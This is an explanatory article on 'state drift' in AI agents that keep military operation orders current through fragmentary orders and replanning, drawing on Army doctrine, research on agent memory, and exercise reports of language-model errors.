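# State drift in military plans that AI agents maintain through days of orders and replanning

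## What changes after the order is issued, and what must an agent keep track of?

A military headquarters begins an operation with one long order and then amends it until the operation ends. When enemy units move, bridges fail, or supplies come late, the staff issues short orders that change parts of the long one. The staff also updates its assessments and prepares alternatives in case events go differently. Staff officers have always done this bookkeeping, but part of it could now go to an agent, a language model that works in a loop with software tools and stored notes. The agent would read incoming orders and reports for days and keep the plan current. Militaries have begun testing language models on such work in exercises.

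State drift occurs when an agent's record of the plan, or its use of that record, increasingly diverges from the orders in force or the actual situation. Nobody appears to have measured it directly in a working headquarters. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from Army doctrine, exercise reports, and controlled experiments on agents that keep notes and edit documents. Judging how far that evidence applies requires knowing what a staff changes after the first order goes out and where an agent stores its information.

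### An order and its amendments

An operation starts with an operation order, or OPORD. The Civil Air Patrol, the volunteer auxiliary of the U.S. Air Force, teaches its five paragraphs as situation, mission, execution, service support (now usually "sustainment"), and command and signal. The OPORD of a division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more, generally covers the whole conflict or at least several phases of it, according to *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a U.S. Army paper on division planning in large-scale combat operations (LSCO).

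Changes go out as fragmentary orders (FRAGORDs, or FRAGOs in older usage). An Army training standard on a University of Toledo page calls for a FRAGO that follows the sequence of the operation order (OPORD) and addresses only the parts that have changed. The Department of Defense's entry for *fragmentary order*, in an older edition of the joint dictionary, explains that a short order, usually issued daily, saves the staff from restating what the base order already contains.

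The saving has a price for whoever keeps the plan. No single document contains the plan in force. It exists only as the base order with every later change applied to it, in sequence. Write P₀ for the OPORD and F₁ to Fₙ for the FRAGORDs. The plan after n changes is then

Pₙ = Fₙ(… F₂(F₁(P₀)) …)

FRAGORDs must be applied in sequence. If F₁ sets an attack for 0400 and F₂ moves it to 0600, applying F₂ first puts the attack back at 0400. Anything a FRAGORD leaves out remains as set by the last order that addressed it, so someone who has only the newest FRAGORD cannot tell what else is still in force. Someone who is missing just one FRAGORD has a plan that looks complete, with nothing to show the gap unless a later order mentions the missing one.

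According to the U.S. Army's *The Operations Process* (2012), commanders often give orders by voice when a situation calls for a quick reaction, and at battalion level and above a written FRAGORD then confirms them. Until that FRAGORD arrives, an agent that reads only documents cannot see the order in force.

Doctrine is also revised, so it is easy to cite an edition that is no longer in force. ADP 5-0, published in July 2019, replaced that 2012 manual. The 2012 rules for changing an order appear to have lasted. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, an extract from a commercial handbook for staff officers, states that a change normally needs a FRAGORD and only in exceptional circumstances a new OPORD. FM 5-0, the dedicated planning manual, contains the formats for orders and estimates. Stenson (2022), in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders,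 staffs*, reported that it returned in May 2022, ten years after the Army had rescinded an earlier manual of that number. The Army's January 2026 planning paper lists a November 2024 edition of FM 5-0, which should be treated as the one in force. The U.S. Army's *Operations* (2022), its main manual on fighting, has commanders and staffs assess the operation continually and revise the plan through fragmentary orders. The Army updated that manual in March 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'*.

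### Decisions the plan foresaw and decisions it did not

Planners prepare branches and sequels in advance. A branch is an option for changing the current operation if conditions change, and a sequel is a plan for what follows that operation. Both are worked out to some degree, but neither binds anyone until a commander puts it into effect.

The kind of change the headquarters is making depends on whether such preparation exists. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 1* opens with an imaginary division that loses half its bridging equipment midway through a river crossing. If the planners had prepared a branch for this loss that sends everyone over a single site, the commander who orders it makes an execution decision, which in the 2012 manual means carrying out a planned action under circumstances the order anticipated. Changing a boundary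 between units or moving from one phase to the next is also an execution decision, and a commander may delegate some of these to the staff. If nobody had foreseen the loss, the commander must make an adjustment decision, which means choosing a course of action that modifies the order to meet an unexpected threat or opportunity. Commanders normally approve adjustment decisions themselves.

Either decision responds to what doctrine calls a variance, a difference between the actual situation and what the plan forecast for that time or event. Staffs look for variances, judge whether they matter, and then determine which kind of decision each one requires. Some variances are so large that no branch fits, and the staff has to reframe the problem and write a new plan. The commander may never hear about small ones, because the chief of operations can direct minor changes and notify the cells concerned.

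After an execution decision, the agent already has the new content in its files. It must find the right branch, put it into effect and retire whatever it replaces. The FRAGORD may be one line long, but the work is harder than it looks because a branch the planners wrote three days ago may be based on positions and stocks that have since changed. After an adjustment decision, the content is new, the concept of the operation may change with it, and the staff must coordinate artillery, supply, engineers and the rest again.

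The Army's recent usage is looser than the 2012 definitions. The U.S. Army planning paper counts branches among the "adjustment decisions" that go to planners for the next fight. This refers more to preparing a branch than to executing it.

### Running estimates and the daily cycle

Orders set out what units must do. Each staff section records what it believes about the situation in a running estimate for its own field. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* (Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, Center for Army Lessons Learned, August 2024) uses the ADP 5-0 definition of a running estimate, "the continuous assessment of the current situation" to determine whether the operation is going as the commander intends and whether the force can support the operations planned next. The paper also cites a warning from the 2022 edition of FM 6-0, the manual on command and staff organisation: if a staff lets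 its estimates lapse, it may get things wrong or leave them out, and the commander may then approve a flawed plan or make a bad decision.

An estimate contains facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units two levels down, enemy activities, civil considerations, and the staff section's conclusions and recommendations, with their risks. Villanueva and colleagues complain that staffs brief the raw figures and neglect the conclusions. They give the example of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, where the commander needs the nine and the staff should be able to produce the other numbers on request. The example also shows why an estimate is hard to keep current. If a report changes the four to a one, the nine is wrong until someone redoes the sum, and the staff won't get a separate report that the total has changed.

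The observation from Villanueva and colleagues that bears most directly on drift is that staffs on the usual meeting schedule update their estimates only once or twice a day, in time for the next meeting. If changes arrive evenly around the clock and updates come every T hours, a change waits T/2 hours on average before it enters the estimate, which is twelve hours with one update a day and six with two. Villanueva and colleagues draw on what observers saw at several warfighter exercises, the Army's large command-post exercises. They give no count of bad decisions that followed from stale estimates, and their views are not the Army's official position. They propose updating the estimates constantly, whatever the meeting schedule, and keeping them open to the whole staff, which a headquarters might want software to do.

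The meeting schedule, or battle rhythm, repeats daily in most exercises. The U.S. Army planning paper describes a division that reviews its situation afresh at a battle update brief. Planners develop courses of action in a working group and take them to the commander for approval at a plans update brief. A daily fragmentary order (FRAGORD) turns the approved plan into orders, and units make final adjustments at a synchronisation meeting. In an assessment working group, senior officers then ask where the division is, where it is supposed to be and what needs to change, and their answers start the next round.

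Three groups of planners work through this cycle at once. The current operations cell controls the present fight, the future operations cell prepares the next one, and the plans cell works on what comes after that. The planning paper uses the example of the U.S. 9th Infantry Division in Normandy in June 1944. The division passed through another division's lines on June 14, seized bridgeheads across the Douve by June 16, reached the west coast of the peninsula by June 18 and turned north to attack Cherbourg on June 19. Under today's organisation, one cell would have run the passage of lines while a second finished the orders for the river crossing and a third planned the attacks further west. One change can affect all three plans, because each phase must start in the conditions in which the previous one ends.

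Plans also become more detailed as execution approaches. The plans cell works by the day, and the future operations cell refines its plan into a schedule of two- or four-hour blocks. The average twelve-hour delay in a once-daily estimate spans six two-hour blocks. Future operations planners must also revisit the plans cell's assumptions and, as reports come in, confirm each one as fact or remove it.

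Much of this information is handed over badly. According to the same paper, the handover from the plans cell is "typically nothing more than digital products dropped in a folder". Staff often produce FRAGORDs in a similar way. Each section leaves its contribution in a folder, and one planner compiles them, fills in some blanks and publishes the result. The paper concludes that this does not work, and recommends a face-to-face briefing for the handover and a senior officer's review before publication. An agent that took over the compiling would start with the same incomplete contributions.

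### How an agent holds the plan

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one run to the next. Training fixes its parameters beforehand, so all information about the current operation must reach it as text each time it runs. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This limit is measured in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Leading models have context windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

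Besides the division's base order, FRAGORDs and reports, the context window has to hold the agent's instructions, the output of every tool it has used, and its own earlier writing. Suppose, for illustration, that the window holds 400,000 tokens, the OPORD and its annexes fill 150,000, and each day adds 100,000 more. The window is then full after (400,000 − 150,000) / 100,000 = 2.5 days, and a larger one would only take longer to fill.

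When an agent's history grows too long, the usual solution is compaction. The program that runs the agent replaces the older part of the history with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model writes itself. From then on, the agent works from the summary instead of the original orders, even where the summary has left something out or added something.

Agents can also store text outside the window, in notes or plan files. Notes are short entries that the agent looks up when it needs them. A plan file is a document that the agent maintains over time, such as a consolidated order, a synchronisation matrix or a table of unit locations. Stored text survives compaction, but it has no effect until the agent reads it back into the window. It also stays the same until the agent rewrites it, so a note that lists a bridge as open will be out of date if the bridge is later destroyed.

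The working record is everything the agent carries from one revision cycle to the next: notes, summaries, plan documents and stored facts. A revision cycle is one round in which orders or reports arrive and the agent updates the plan. The same value can appear in several parts of the record. The time of a river crossing, for example, might be in the FRAGORD that set it, a summary, a note and two tables of the plan file. A change has to reach every copy the agent may later consult, a problem human staffs also have with slides and map boards.

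### The items to track

The items in the record change and lapse in different ways. The table groups them into seven kinds, with invented examples from a river crossing.

| Item | Example | What changes or ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Order in force | 2nd Brigade crosses first | A later order on the same matter |
| Temporary exception | Ambulances may use the assault bridge until 1800 | The clock or a stated event, often with no further message |
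| Standing prohibition | No artillery fire near the hospital | An order that expressly lifts it |
| Fact | Both bridges are open | The next report, or an unreported event |
| Assumption | The road on the far bank will carry tanks | Reconnaissance that confirms or refutes it |
| Derived value | The crossing takes six hours | A change in any figure that went into it |
| Condition that triggers a branch | If one bridge fails, send everyone over the other | The condition comes true, or the branch lapses |

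An agent cannot tell whether an item still applies from its age or from how long it has gone without a mention. It has to know what kind of item it is. The ambulance rule is an exception that has expired by 1801 although no message has cancelled it, and an agent that waits for a cancellation will keep applying it. The hospital rule is a prohibition, and it remains fully in force even though it may have been in the base order since the first day and no FRAGORD has mentioned it since.

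The wording of a plan does not always show whether a statement is a fact or an assumption. "The road will carry tanks" may be an engineer's report or a planner's guess, and if it is a guess, someone has to check it before the tanks arrive. If the record drops the label "assumption", later readers may not know that the statement needs checking. This is presumably why the U.S. Army's 2022 operations manual has commanders review assumptions continuously.

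Derived values need the most work. Suppose 600 vehicles must cross on two bridges, each of which takes 50 vehicles an hour. The crossing lasts 600 / (2 × 50) = 6 hours, so if it begins at 2200 it ends at 0400, in the dark. If one bridge is then reported down, the crossing lasts 12 hours and ends at 1000, in full daylight. The report covers only the bridge, not the end time, the daylight or the air defence cover that the staff arranged for the night. The staff may have fixed that cover three days earlier using the old figure, because the planning paper puts requests for such outside support 72 to 96 hours ahead of execution. To update the plan correctly, the agent must know which values depend on the number of bridges and recalculate each one.

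The same report also meets the condition for the branch in the last row of the table. Staffs keep such conditions in a decision support matrix, which lists the decision points, the criteria for each, the actions that follow, and the units responsible for watching and reporting. An agent keeping the record has to compare every incoming fact with every condition in the matrix, including those for branches that nobody has mentioned for days. When a condition is met, the agent has to tell the commander that the decision is due. The decision remains the commander's, and the old plan stays in force until the order comes, even though its crossing time is already wrong.

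## What is state drift, and what does it look like over four days of changes?

An agent that keeps a plan can be wrong about what headquarters has ordered, what is happening on the ground, or both. Suppose the orders in force return a battalion to the reserve at noon. At 1500 the agent's working record still lists the battalion as on loan to another unit, but the battalion is stuck on a blocked road. The record conflicts with the orders. It is right that the commander has no reserve to use, but only by coincidence, and once the road clears it will be wrong about that too.

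State drift is a growing mismatch between the agent's record or actions and either the orders or conditions on the ground. A mismatch between the orders and conditions on the ground is a variance, which is for the commander to deal with. For example, if a broken bridge makes the ordered crossing time impossible, an agent whose record contains both facts has not drifted.

The definition covers the agent's actions as well as its record because correcting an entry does not undo what the agent has already done with it. If an agent requests 36,000 litres of fuel on day 1 and corrects its own table to 45,000 on day 2, the table is right but the request is still 9,000 litres short. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry stored information from task to task, therefore examines permissions, open commitments and effects in the outside world as well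 as memories. It also warns that an old summary can override fresh evidence just because a search returns it more readily.

*World Model Science* (2026) measures drift as the distance between the state an agent's behaviour implies and the correct state. It splits the state into seven components, including task progress, beliefs about the environment, constraints and the current plan, and leaves out any that cannot be observed in a given test. In a headquarters, an evaluator could reconstruct the orders in force from the files. Checking the record against the actual situation is harder, because nobody has a complete account of that situation.

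### An invented river crossing

In this invented example, a brigade receives an OPORD on the morning of day 1 that sets a river crossing for 0400 on day 3. The OPORD names 3rd Battalion as the reserve and provides 36,000 litres of fuel, 300 litres for each of 120 vehicles. A branch plan sends in the reserve if the brigade loses a bridge. Five FRAGORDs follow.

| Order | Issued | Content |
|---|---|---|
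| FRAGORD 1 | Day 1, 2000 | The crossing moves to 0600 on day 3 |
| FRAGORD 2 | Day 2, 0700 | 3rd Battalion goes to a neighbouring brigade from noon on day 2 to noon on day 3 |
| FRAGORD 3 | Day 2, 1500 | 30 more vehicles join the crossing |
| FRAGORD 4 | Day 2, 1900 | No artillery fire around the hospital until further notice |
| FRAGORD 5 | Day 3, 0100 | The crossing slips by 24 hours |

The correct state is the OPORD with the FRAGORDs applied in sequence. FRAGORD 1 sets the crossing for 0600 on day 3, and FRAGORD 5 adds 24 hours to whatever time is then in force, so the brigade crosses at 0600 on day 4. An agent that had lost FRAGORD 1 would add the 24 hours to the original time and get 0400 on day 4. That time appears in none of the six documents, so nobody could trace the mistake by searching them for it.

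The fuel requirement is (120 + 30) × 300 = 45,000 litres, although FRAGORD 3 mentions only vehicles. The hospital restriction has no end date, so it still applies. 3rd Battalion's status depends on the time as well as the orders. It is on loan from noon on day 2 until noon on day 3, and is otherwise the reserve, as assigned in the OPORD.

The next table gives the correct state at seven moments. The last column shows how many of the five items in the middle columns are wrong in a record that the agent wrote on day 1 and never updated.

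| Moment | Crossing | 3rd Battalion | Fuel (litres) | Hospital restriction | Reserve available for the branch at the crossing? | Errors in a frozen record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 0900 | 0400, day 3 | Reserve | 36,000 | None | Yes | 0 |
| Day 1, 2100 | 0600, day 3 | Reserve | 36,000 | None | Yes | 1 |
| Day 2, 1300 | 0600, day 3 | On loan | 36,000 | None | No | 3 |
| Day 2, 1600 | 0600, day 3 | On loan | 45,000 | None | No | 4 |
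| Day 2, 2000 | 0600, day 3 | On loan | 45,000 | In force | No | 5 |
| Day 3, 0200 | 0600, day 4 | On loan | 45,000 | In force | Yes | 4 |
| Day 3, 1300 | 0600, day 4 | Reserve | 45,000 | In force | Yes | 3 |

No message arrives between the last two rows. The brigade has its reserve again because the loan has run out. The branch also changes twice without being mentioned in any FRAGORD. FRAGORD 2 makes it unworkable because the battalion would be away at the time of the crossing, and FRAGORD 5 makes it workable again by moving the crossing to after the battalion's return.

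An agent could store all six documents word for word and still not have the last row of the table. *Beyond Memory* (2026) argues more generally that the next barrier to reliability for agents on long tasks is keeping a usable picture of the current world, and that retaining more history will not be enough.

These answers come from the orders, which don't establish whether 3rd Battalion is actually back in its assembly area at 1300 on day 3. An agent that infers from the time that the battalion has returned should label that as an inference until a report confirms it.

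### Does the gap always widen?

The number of errors in the frozen record rises to five through day 2, then falls to three while the agent does nothing. It falls because the plan has changed back towards the old record. Anyone who checked only at 2000 on day 2 and at 1300 on day 3 might conclude that the agent was catching up.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors accumulate and persist in a memory an agent keeps rewriting, because a wrong entry becomes the input to later ones. It distinguishes *semantic drift*, the distortion of facts through repeated summarising, from *procedural drift*, the reinforcement of poor working habits. Semantic drift is one route to state drift, while procedural drift is a different problem. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper proposes a conceptual framework and supports the claim by analysis.

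A measurement from coding tasks is weak evidence the other way. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) ran one model inside several different harnesses, the programs that feed a model its input and carry out its actions, and compared the resulting beliefs. The average distance between them did not grow steadily. It was 0.410 after one step, 0.399 after five, 0.449 after eight and 0.447 after twenty. But this is a distance between versions of an agent, and two versions can stay equally far apart while both move away from the truth. Twenty steps of coding are also very different from four days of orders.

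The same experiment shows that a single number can hide drift, because the total can stay the same while the individual errors change. The frozen record has four errors at 1600 on day 2 and four at 0200 on day 3. Between those checks, the error about the branch disappears and a new one appears that is worse for the hospital: the restriction covering it is missing. "Growing" in the definition therefore describes a tendency over many revision cycles, and a given check may find no more errors than the last.

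### Errors that resemble drift

Suppose an officer asks at 0200 on day 3 when the brigade crosses, and the agent answers 0600 that day, even though FRAGORD 5, which changed the time, has been in force for an hour. This may be a retrieval failure, in which the order is in the agent's files but the search did not bring it into the context window. Better search would fix that, but it would not fix a supersession failure, in which the order was in the window and the agent used the old time anyway.

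A reasoning error is different because the agent's information is current. The agent starts from the right order and the right previous time, but adds 24 hours incorrectly and gets 0600 on day 5.

Each of these is a single event, whereas state drift lasts from one revision cycle to the next. The wrong crossing time becomes part of the drift when the agent keeps using it or writes it into the plan file, where the agent will treat it as settled in the next cycle. If the agent gives one wrong answer and the next lookup is correct, the record is no worse than before.

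A plan can also be wrong from the start. If the vehicles need 400 litres each, the OPORD's figure of 300 leaves the enlarged force 150 × 100 = 15,000 litres short. An agent that calculates 45,000 litres from the OPORD's figure repeats the staff's mistake without adding to it. The agent begins to drift when consumption reports show 400 litres and its record still lists 300 without noting the conflict.

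*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines "state drift" more narrowly, as an agent acting on a stale or incomplete version of a fact even though the relevant fact is in the text the model reads. This is close to a supersession failure, although "incomplete" also includes cases where nothing has been replaced. If compaction drops FRAGORD 4 from a summary and the agent then plans artillery fire next to the hospital, Fan and colleagues would call it a retrieval failure. Under the broader definition it is drift, because the working record no longer matches the orders. The paper's results therefore cover only one part of the problem.

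To separate their kind of drift from other failures, they put a series of questions to each wrong answer and stop at the first one that explains it:

1. Was the correct fact missing from the context?
2. Was the reference answer itself badly defined?
3. Did the agent answer a different question from the one asked?
4. Was the answer right but in the wrong format?
5. Did the agent make up a value when it should have declined to answer?
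6. Did the agent use the current value and then reason badly from it?

They count a failure as drift only if it survives all six and the answer matches an outdated or misapplied version of a fact that was still available. If the evidence supports no label, they discard the case.

The procedure is cautious, but the labels are still uncertain. Fan and colleagues used language models as judges and had two people check 12 cases, half of them chosen because the judges disagreed. The model judge labelled six of the 12 as drift, while one person labelled one and the other labelled three. An evaluator in a headquarters who sorted an agent's mistakes by reading its logs would probably run into similar disagreements.

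### Five types of case

The judges were even less reliable at identifying causes. Two passes by the same model agreed reasonably well on whether a failure was drift, but hardly better than chance on what had caused the wrong value. So Fan and colleagues built test scenarios in which they chose the cause in advance. They write each scenario as a sequence of events, such as a rule, an update, a temporary exception or a retraction. A program replays the events to compute the correct answer, much as the table above replays the FRAGORDs. The program also runs shortcuts, such as using the latest mention, using the most frequent value or repeating a stated total without recalculating it. A scenario is a trap if at least one shortcut gives a different answer from the full replay. A language model then turns the events into conversations about research projects, shopping or personal finance.

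They distinguish five types. In a *status* case, a value has changed but the agent sticks to an earlier, more emphatic commitment. In one scenario, a user has a standing rule that a quarterly bonus above $6,200 goes into a retirement account and one below $1,900 stays in the bank. A bonus of $7,017 arrives, and the user says firmly that it will go to retirement. The next bonus is $1,517, and the user asks whether it goes to retirement "like last time, right?" Under the rule, it should stay in the bank. In the river crossing, the agent would make the same error if an officer asked at 0200 on day 3 whether the brigade was still crossing at 0600 that morning and the agent said yes. Status errors also include missing the end of a temporary exception. If the agent still lists 3rd Battalion as on loan at 1300 on day 3, it has made a status error, even though no new order arrived to alert it.

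In a *sequence* case, nobody recalculates a derived value after its inputs change. For example, a shopper orders 10 snack packs a week and says that two weeks will need 20. Later the shopper cuts the weekly number to seven and asks for the two-week total. The correct answer is 14, but an agent that reuses the earlier total will answer 20. For the brigade, the outdated figure is 36,000 litres.

In a *salience* case, the right information is present, but the model overlooks it in favor of something mentioned more often or more prominently. Fan and colleagues found a clear example in an older memory test. A user mentions once, in a question about plants, a small fish tank set up for a friend's child. The user also describes a second tank and talks at length about a third, which has a name. Asked how many tanks there are, "including the one I set up for my friend's kid", the model answered two.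 With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model correctly answered three, so the extra reasoning did not help in this one case.

The boundary between salience and status is blurry. Salience is supposed to cover cases where nothing has been superseded, but one of the research scenarios also involves an update. A team has a rule that its best-scoring model goes in the main table. Members keep mentioning their usual model, which scores 0.448, but another model has quietly improved from 0.338 to 0.695 and should get the place. The agent needs to notice the new score as well as resist the repetition.

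It is hard to identify the cause of an error from an agent's answer alone. Suppose every report mentions the brigade's original 120 vehicles and only FRAGORD 3 mentions the other 30. An agent that overlooks the 30 makes a salience error and gives the fuel requirement as 36,000 litres. An agent that has counted all 150 but repeats the old fuel total makes a sequence error and gives the same figure. Asking how many vehicles there are would distinguish the two errors, because the first agent would answer 120 and the second 150.

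*Compound* cases combine several mechanisms. Whether the brigade can use its branch at the crossing depends on the delay, the loan and the loan's expiry. At 0200 on day 3 the correct answer is yes, since 3rd Battalion returns 18 hours before the crossing. An agent will wrongly answer no if it has missed FRAGORD 5 and so places the crossing inside the loan period, or if it has the new crossing time but treats the loan as open-ended. The staff might then take a battalion from somewhere else to fill a gap that no longer exists. An agent that has missed both FRAGORD 2 and FRAGORD 5 will answer yes because its two errors cancel out, so a test that checked only the answer would not detect either error.

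Fan and colleagues make the task easier by stating explicitly in their conversations which facts depend on which. In the river crossing, no order connects the loan to the branch, so an agent would have to discover the connection. Its performance on their compound cases might therefore overstate how well it would do with real orders.

In the fifth type, called *anti-trap*, the agent makes the opposite mistake and discards an old answer that still holds. Suppose a liaison officer mentions on day 3 that the hospital has begun moving patients out. The remark is newer than FRAGORD 4 and concerns the same place, but it is not an order, and the restriction stands until an order lifts it. An agent that always follows the latest message would delete the restriction. Anti-trap cases guard against an agent learning to handle the other four types by distrusting everything old. The other four are still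 needed, because an agent that never updated anything would pass every anti-trap case.

Some errors fit none of the five types. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), which tests agents on instructions that users revise partway through, found that agents often took in a replacement value and then put it in the wrong place. In the river crossing, an agent could read the 24-hour delay correctly but also apply it to the loan of 3rd Battalion. Its record would then keep the battalion away until noon on day 4, six hours after the brigade crosses. That would be correct if FRAGORD 2 had lent the battalion "until six hours after the crossing". On the day it was issued, this wording would have meant noon on day 3, the same time the real order set. If the record contains only that time, the agent can't tell which wording the order used.

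An entry can also be accurate in its content but wrong about its authority. *EAIR* (2026), a set of tests for groups of business agents, calls this "information-state drift". In one test, a finance manager is personally inclined to approve an 18% discount, but the committee that decides on discounts has never seen the request. The information passes through six roles, and the test checks whether it is still presented as only an inclination at the end. This is deliberately difficult because the customer database permits only four status values, and none of them means "one person's view, approver absent". A plan file could create the same problem for the liaison officer's remark if its only options for the hospital restriction were "in force" and "lifted".

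## What have military exercises shown about language models that keep plans current?

Since 2024, staff colleges, a combat brigade and several senior commands have tried language models in their planning. Their published accounts give many figures on speed, but none compares a plan that a model had maintained through several days of changes with the orders then in force, so nobody outside these organisations knows how much drift occurs in the field. The accounts do list errors that officers caught, and they describe working methods that could carry an error from one revision cycle into the next. Most of the writers ran the exercise they describe and favour the tools, so the errors they admit to are believable, but there may have been others.

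### Three orders at Fort Polk

The most detailed list of errors comes from 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which took AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Units at the center fight a resident opposing force. Three of the brigade's staff officers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, report that the staff produced three complete operation orders in about 23 hours each, which left subordinate units the two-thirds of the planning time that the Army reserves for them.

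For one order, the plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defence for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the talk, and half an hour later a model had turned the transcript into a first draft in the Army's format. The officers had worked out the concept themselves. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, says the staff did not use AI to develop courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space".

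The models' output contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, and time-distance figures that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The models also invented control measures, which are the named lines, points and areas on a map that mark where units should go and stop. The invented names were plausible but did not exist in the original order. The officers warn that any one of these errors in a published order could have led units to fire on their own side or miss a link-up. Section chiefs caught the errors because they did not assume the output was correct.

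The officers give no counts, so the frequency of such errors is unknown. Someone evidently compared the output with the original order, but only to check new text during a planning cycle of about a day. Each of the three complete orders was also in effect a fresh start, so an error in one was less likely to carry over to the next than it would be to persist in a single plan amended for ten days.

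One of the brigade's uses did resemble keeping a plan current. Each time the staff refined the concept, they had to update timelines, tasks, matrices and rehearsal materials, and an AI tool did much of that work. A FRAGORD leaves this recalculation of derived values to its readers. The officers say the tool freed them to assess the plan, but they don't report how often a timeline was left out of date after a change.

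If an invented phase line gets into the plan file unnoticed, the next FRAGORD may use it, and a battalion would then have to report crossing a line that is not on its map. A travel time that is an hour too short would put the same error into every timetable built on it.

### What the brigade's officers recommend

The three officers want a brigade to have a single source of truth, version control and named validators before it adopts any AI tool. They say a brigade that lacks these measures is worse off with AI than without it. They base this judgement on one rotation, with no second brigade for comparison, but each measure addresses a recognisable problem.

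A single source of truth is one authoritative copy that everyone uses, so that two tables cannot give different crossing times. Version control preserves earlier states of a document and shows what changed between them. In the invented river crossing, it would let the staff trace the impossible time of 0400 on day 4 to an update that had skipped FRAGORD 1. A named validator is the person who must approve a given type of product, such as a synchronisation matrix.

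These recommendations all work best when somebody changes or publishes something, and less well when an item expires without any announcement. For example, when the loan of 3rd Battalion ends at noon on day 3, no new version appears and no validator receives anything to approve. A brigade could follow every recommendation and still list the battalion as away.

The officers also tell units to assume that connections will fail and to rehearse planning without the tools. Their own tools ran on an unclassified network that nobody was jamming. If an agent loses its connection while commanders keep giving orders by voice, its record stops updating, and someone has to bring it up to date before the staff can rely on it again.

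### A model as the higher headquarters

Drift has more time to develop in a longer exercise. Thad Weist, a retired lieutenant colonel who teaches tactics at the Army's Command and General Staff College, describes a two-week exercise in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Sixty-one students played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division during a river crossing. A division relies on the corps above it for orders and intelligence, but the college could spare only one person to play the corps, a medical service officer who was not an expert in targeting or intelligence collection. So a language model on Vantage, an Army data platform, produced much of what the corps would have sent.

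The model wrote daily updates on three divisions, damage assessments and intelligence reports. When the instructors put a neighbouring division 12 hours behind schedule, the model generated two new intelligence requirements about the gap that might open between the units. An agent that keeps a plan current has to trace how a change in one place affects others, as the model did here.

The staff running the exercise also fed the model's summaries back into the system for reference. By day three, the model was describing the enemy's order of march and tempo and recommending key objectives projected five days ahead. Intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, though in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. Weist considers this compounding effect the exercise's most significant discovery and attributes it to "iterative learning". Reusing the summaries had some merit because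 it gave the corps headquarters continuity, and a headquarters that forgot the previous day's battle would be useless for training.

The model's reference material grew, although nothing in the account suggests that anyone retrained the model. More and more of that material was the model's own writing, which matters less in an exercise because the people running it are entitled to make up the enemy. If the model wrote that rocket launchers had reached the crossing site, the instructors could treat them as being there. In an operation, the launchers can be somewhere else even when a summary agrees perfectly with the previous one.

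An invented example shows how the loop could turn a guess into an apparent fact. On day 1 a drone crew reports smoke over an enemy artillery battery, and the agent's summary lists the battery as "probably destroyed". In its day 2 summary, the agent shortens this to "destroyed". On day 3 the agent looks up the battery, finds both summaries, and leaves it out of the enemy's order of march. An officer who checks the order of march against the files will find support for it, but all of that support comes from one report of smoke.

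Counting the same report more than once can greatly inflate confidence. Suppose that, before the report came in, the battery was equally likely to have been destroyed or to have survived, and that such a report is four times as likely if the battery was destroyed. After the report, the odds that it was destroyed are 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who mistakes three documents based on that report for three independent reports will calculate odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or more than 98%, although the documents contain no new observations.

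Longer products make such errors harder to find. If the error rate per page stays the same, 20 pages contain almost seven times as many errors as three and take almost seven times as long to check. The medical officer was also badly placed to spot false statements about artillery or intelligence, because the model was there to fill gaps in that officer's knowledge of both.

Weist warns that models produce plausible but wrong damage assessments even with structured reference documents, that officers under time pressure may accept them, and that the result can be long but shallow. He reports no comparison of the day-three summaries with the corps order or the state of the simulation. The exercise was not set up to measure what repeated summarising loses or adds, though controlled experiments can measure this.

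### Agents that read other agents' work

The college tested agents on mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out its tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks. Fourteen students did the analysis largely by hand in about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. Two students with agents took two hours, or four person-hours, and spent half of that time setting up the agents. Weist and Skyler Kepley, a student at the college, describe the trial in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

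One agent read the whole scenario and the doctrine, and another read the base order and its intelligence annex. A third combined their outputs, and a fourth turned the results into a briefing without access to the original scenario documents. If the first agent had left out a constraint, the fourth could not have found it. The briefing lacked some elements, including risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley attribute these omissions to gaps in the instructions.

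Evaluators rated the agents' briefing as 60% equivalent to the students' version, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and other graphics. A score of 100% would have meant an exact match, so matching any mistakes the students made would have raised the score. The agents wrote running estimates only once, before there was an order to amend. The trial therefore shows that agents can produce a starting estimate quickly, but not whether they could have kept it accurate for a week.

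### Forty reports in sequence

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026), an article in the Army's Field Artillery bulletin, describes a test that comes closer to continuous updating. A student group without an intelligence officer used Anthropic's model Claude to judge which of five courses of action an enemy was following. The students entered 40 scripted reports one at a time. After each report, Claude wrote an assessment that built on the earlier ones and updated a scratch pad to preserve context. About every ten turns, it also built a spreadsheet that tracked the evidence. The scenario covered about two and a half days, from a March evening to a morning briefing.

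Claude's final estimates were 60 to 65% for one course of action and 30 to 35% for a second. The students thought the enemy's heavy bridging equipment pointed more strongly to the second. After 40 inputs, Claude's report still included the equipment as a reason not to rule out the second course, so the disagreement was about how much weight to give it. The students could have corrected the weighting, but chose to let Claude continue and keep Claude's assessment as a contrary view.

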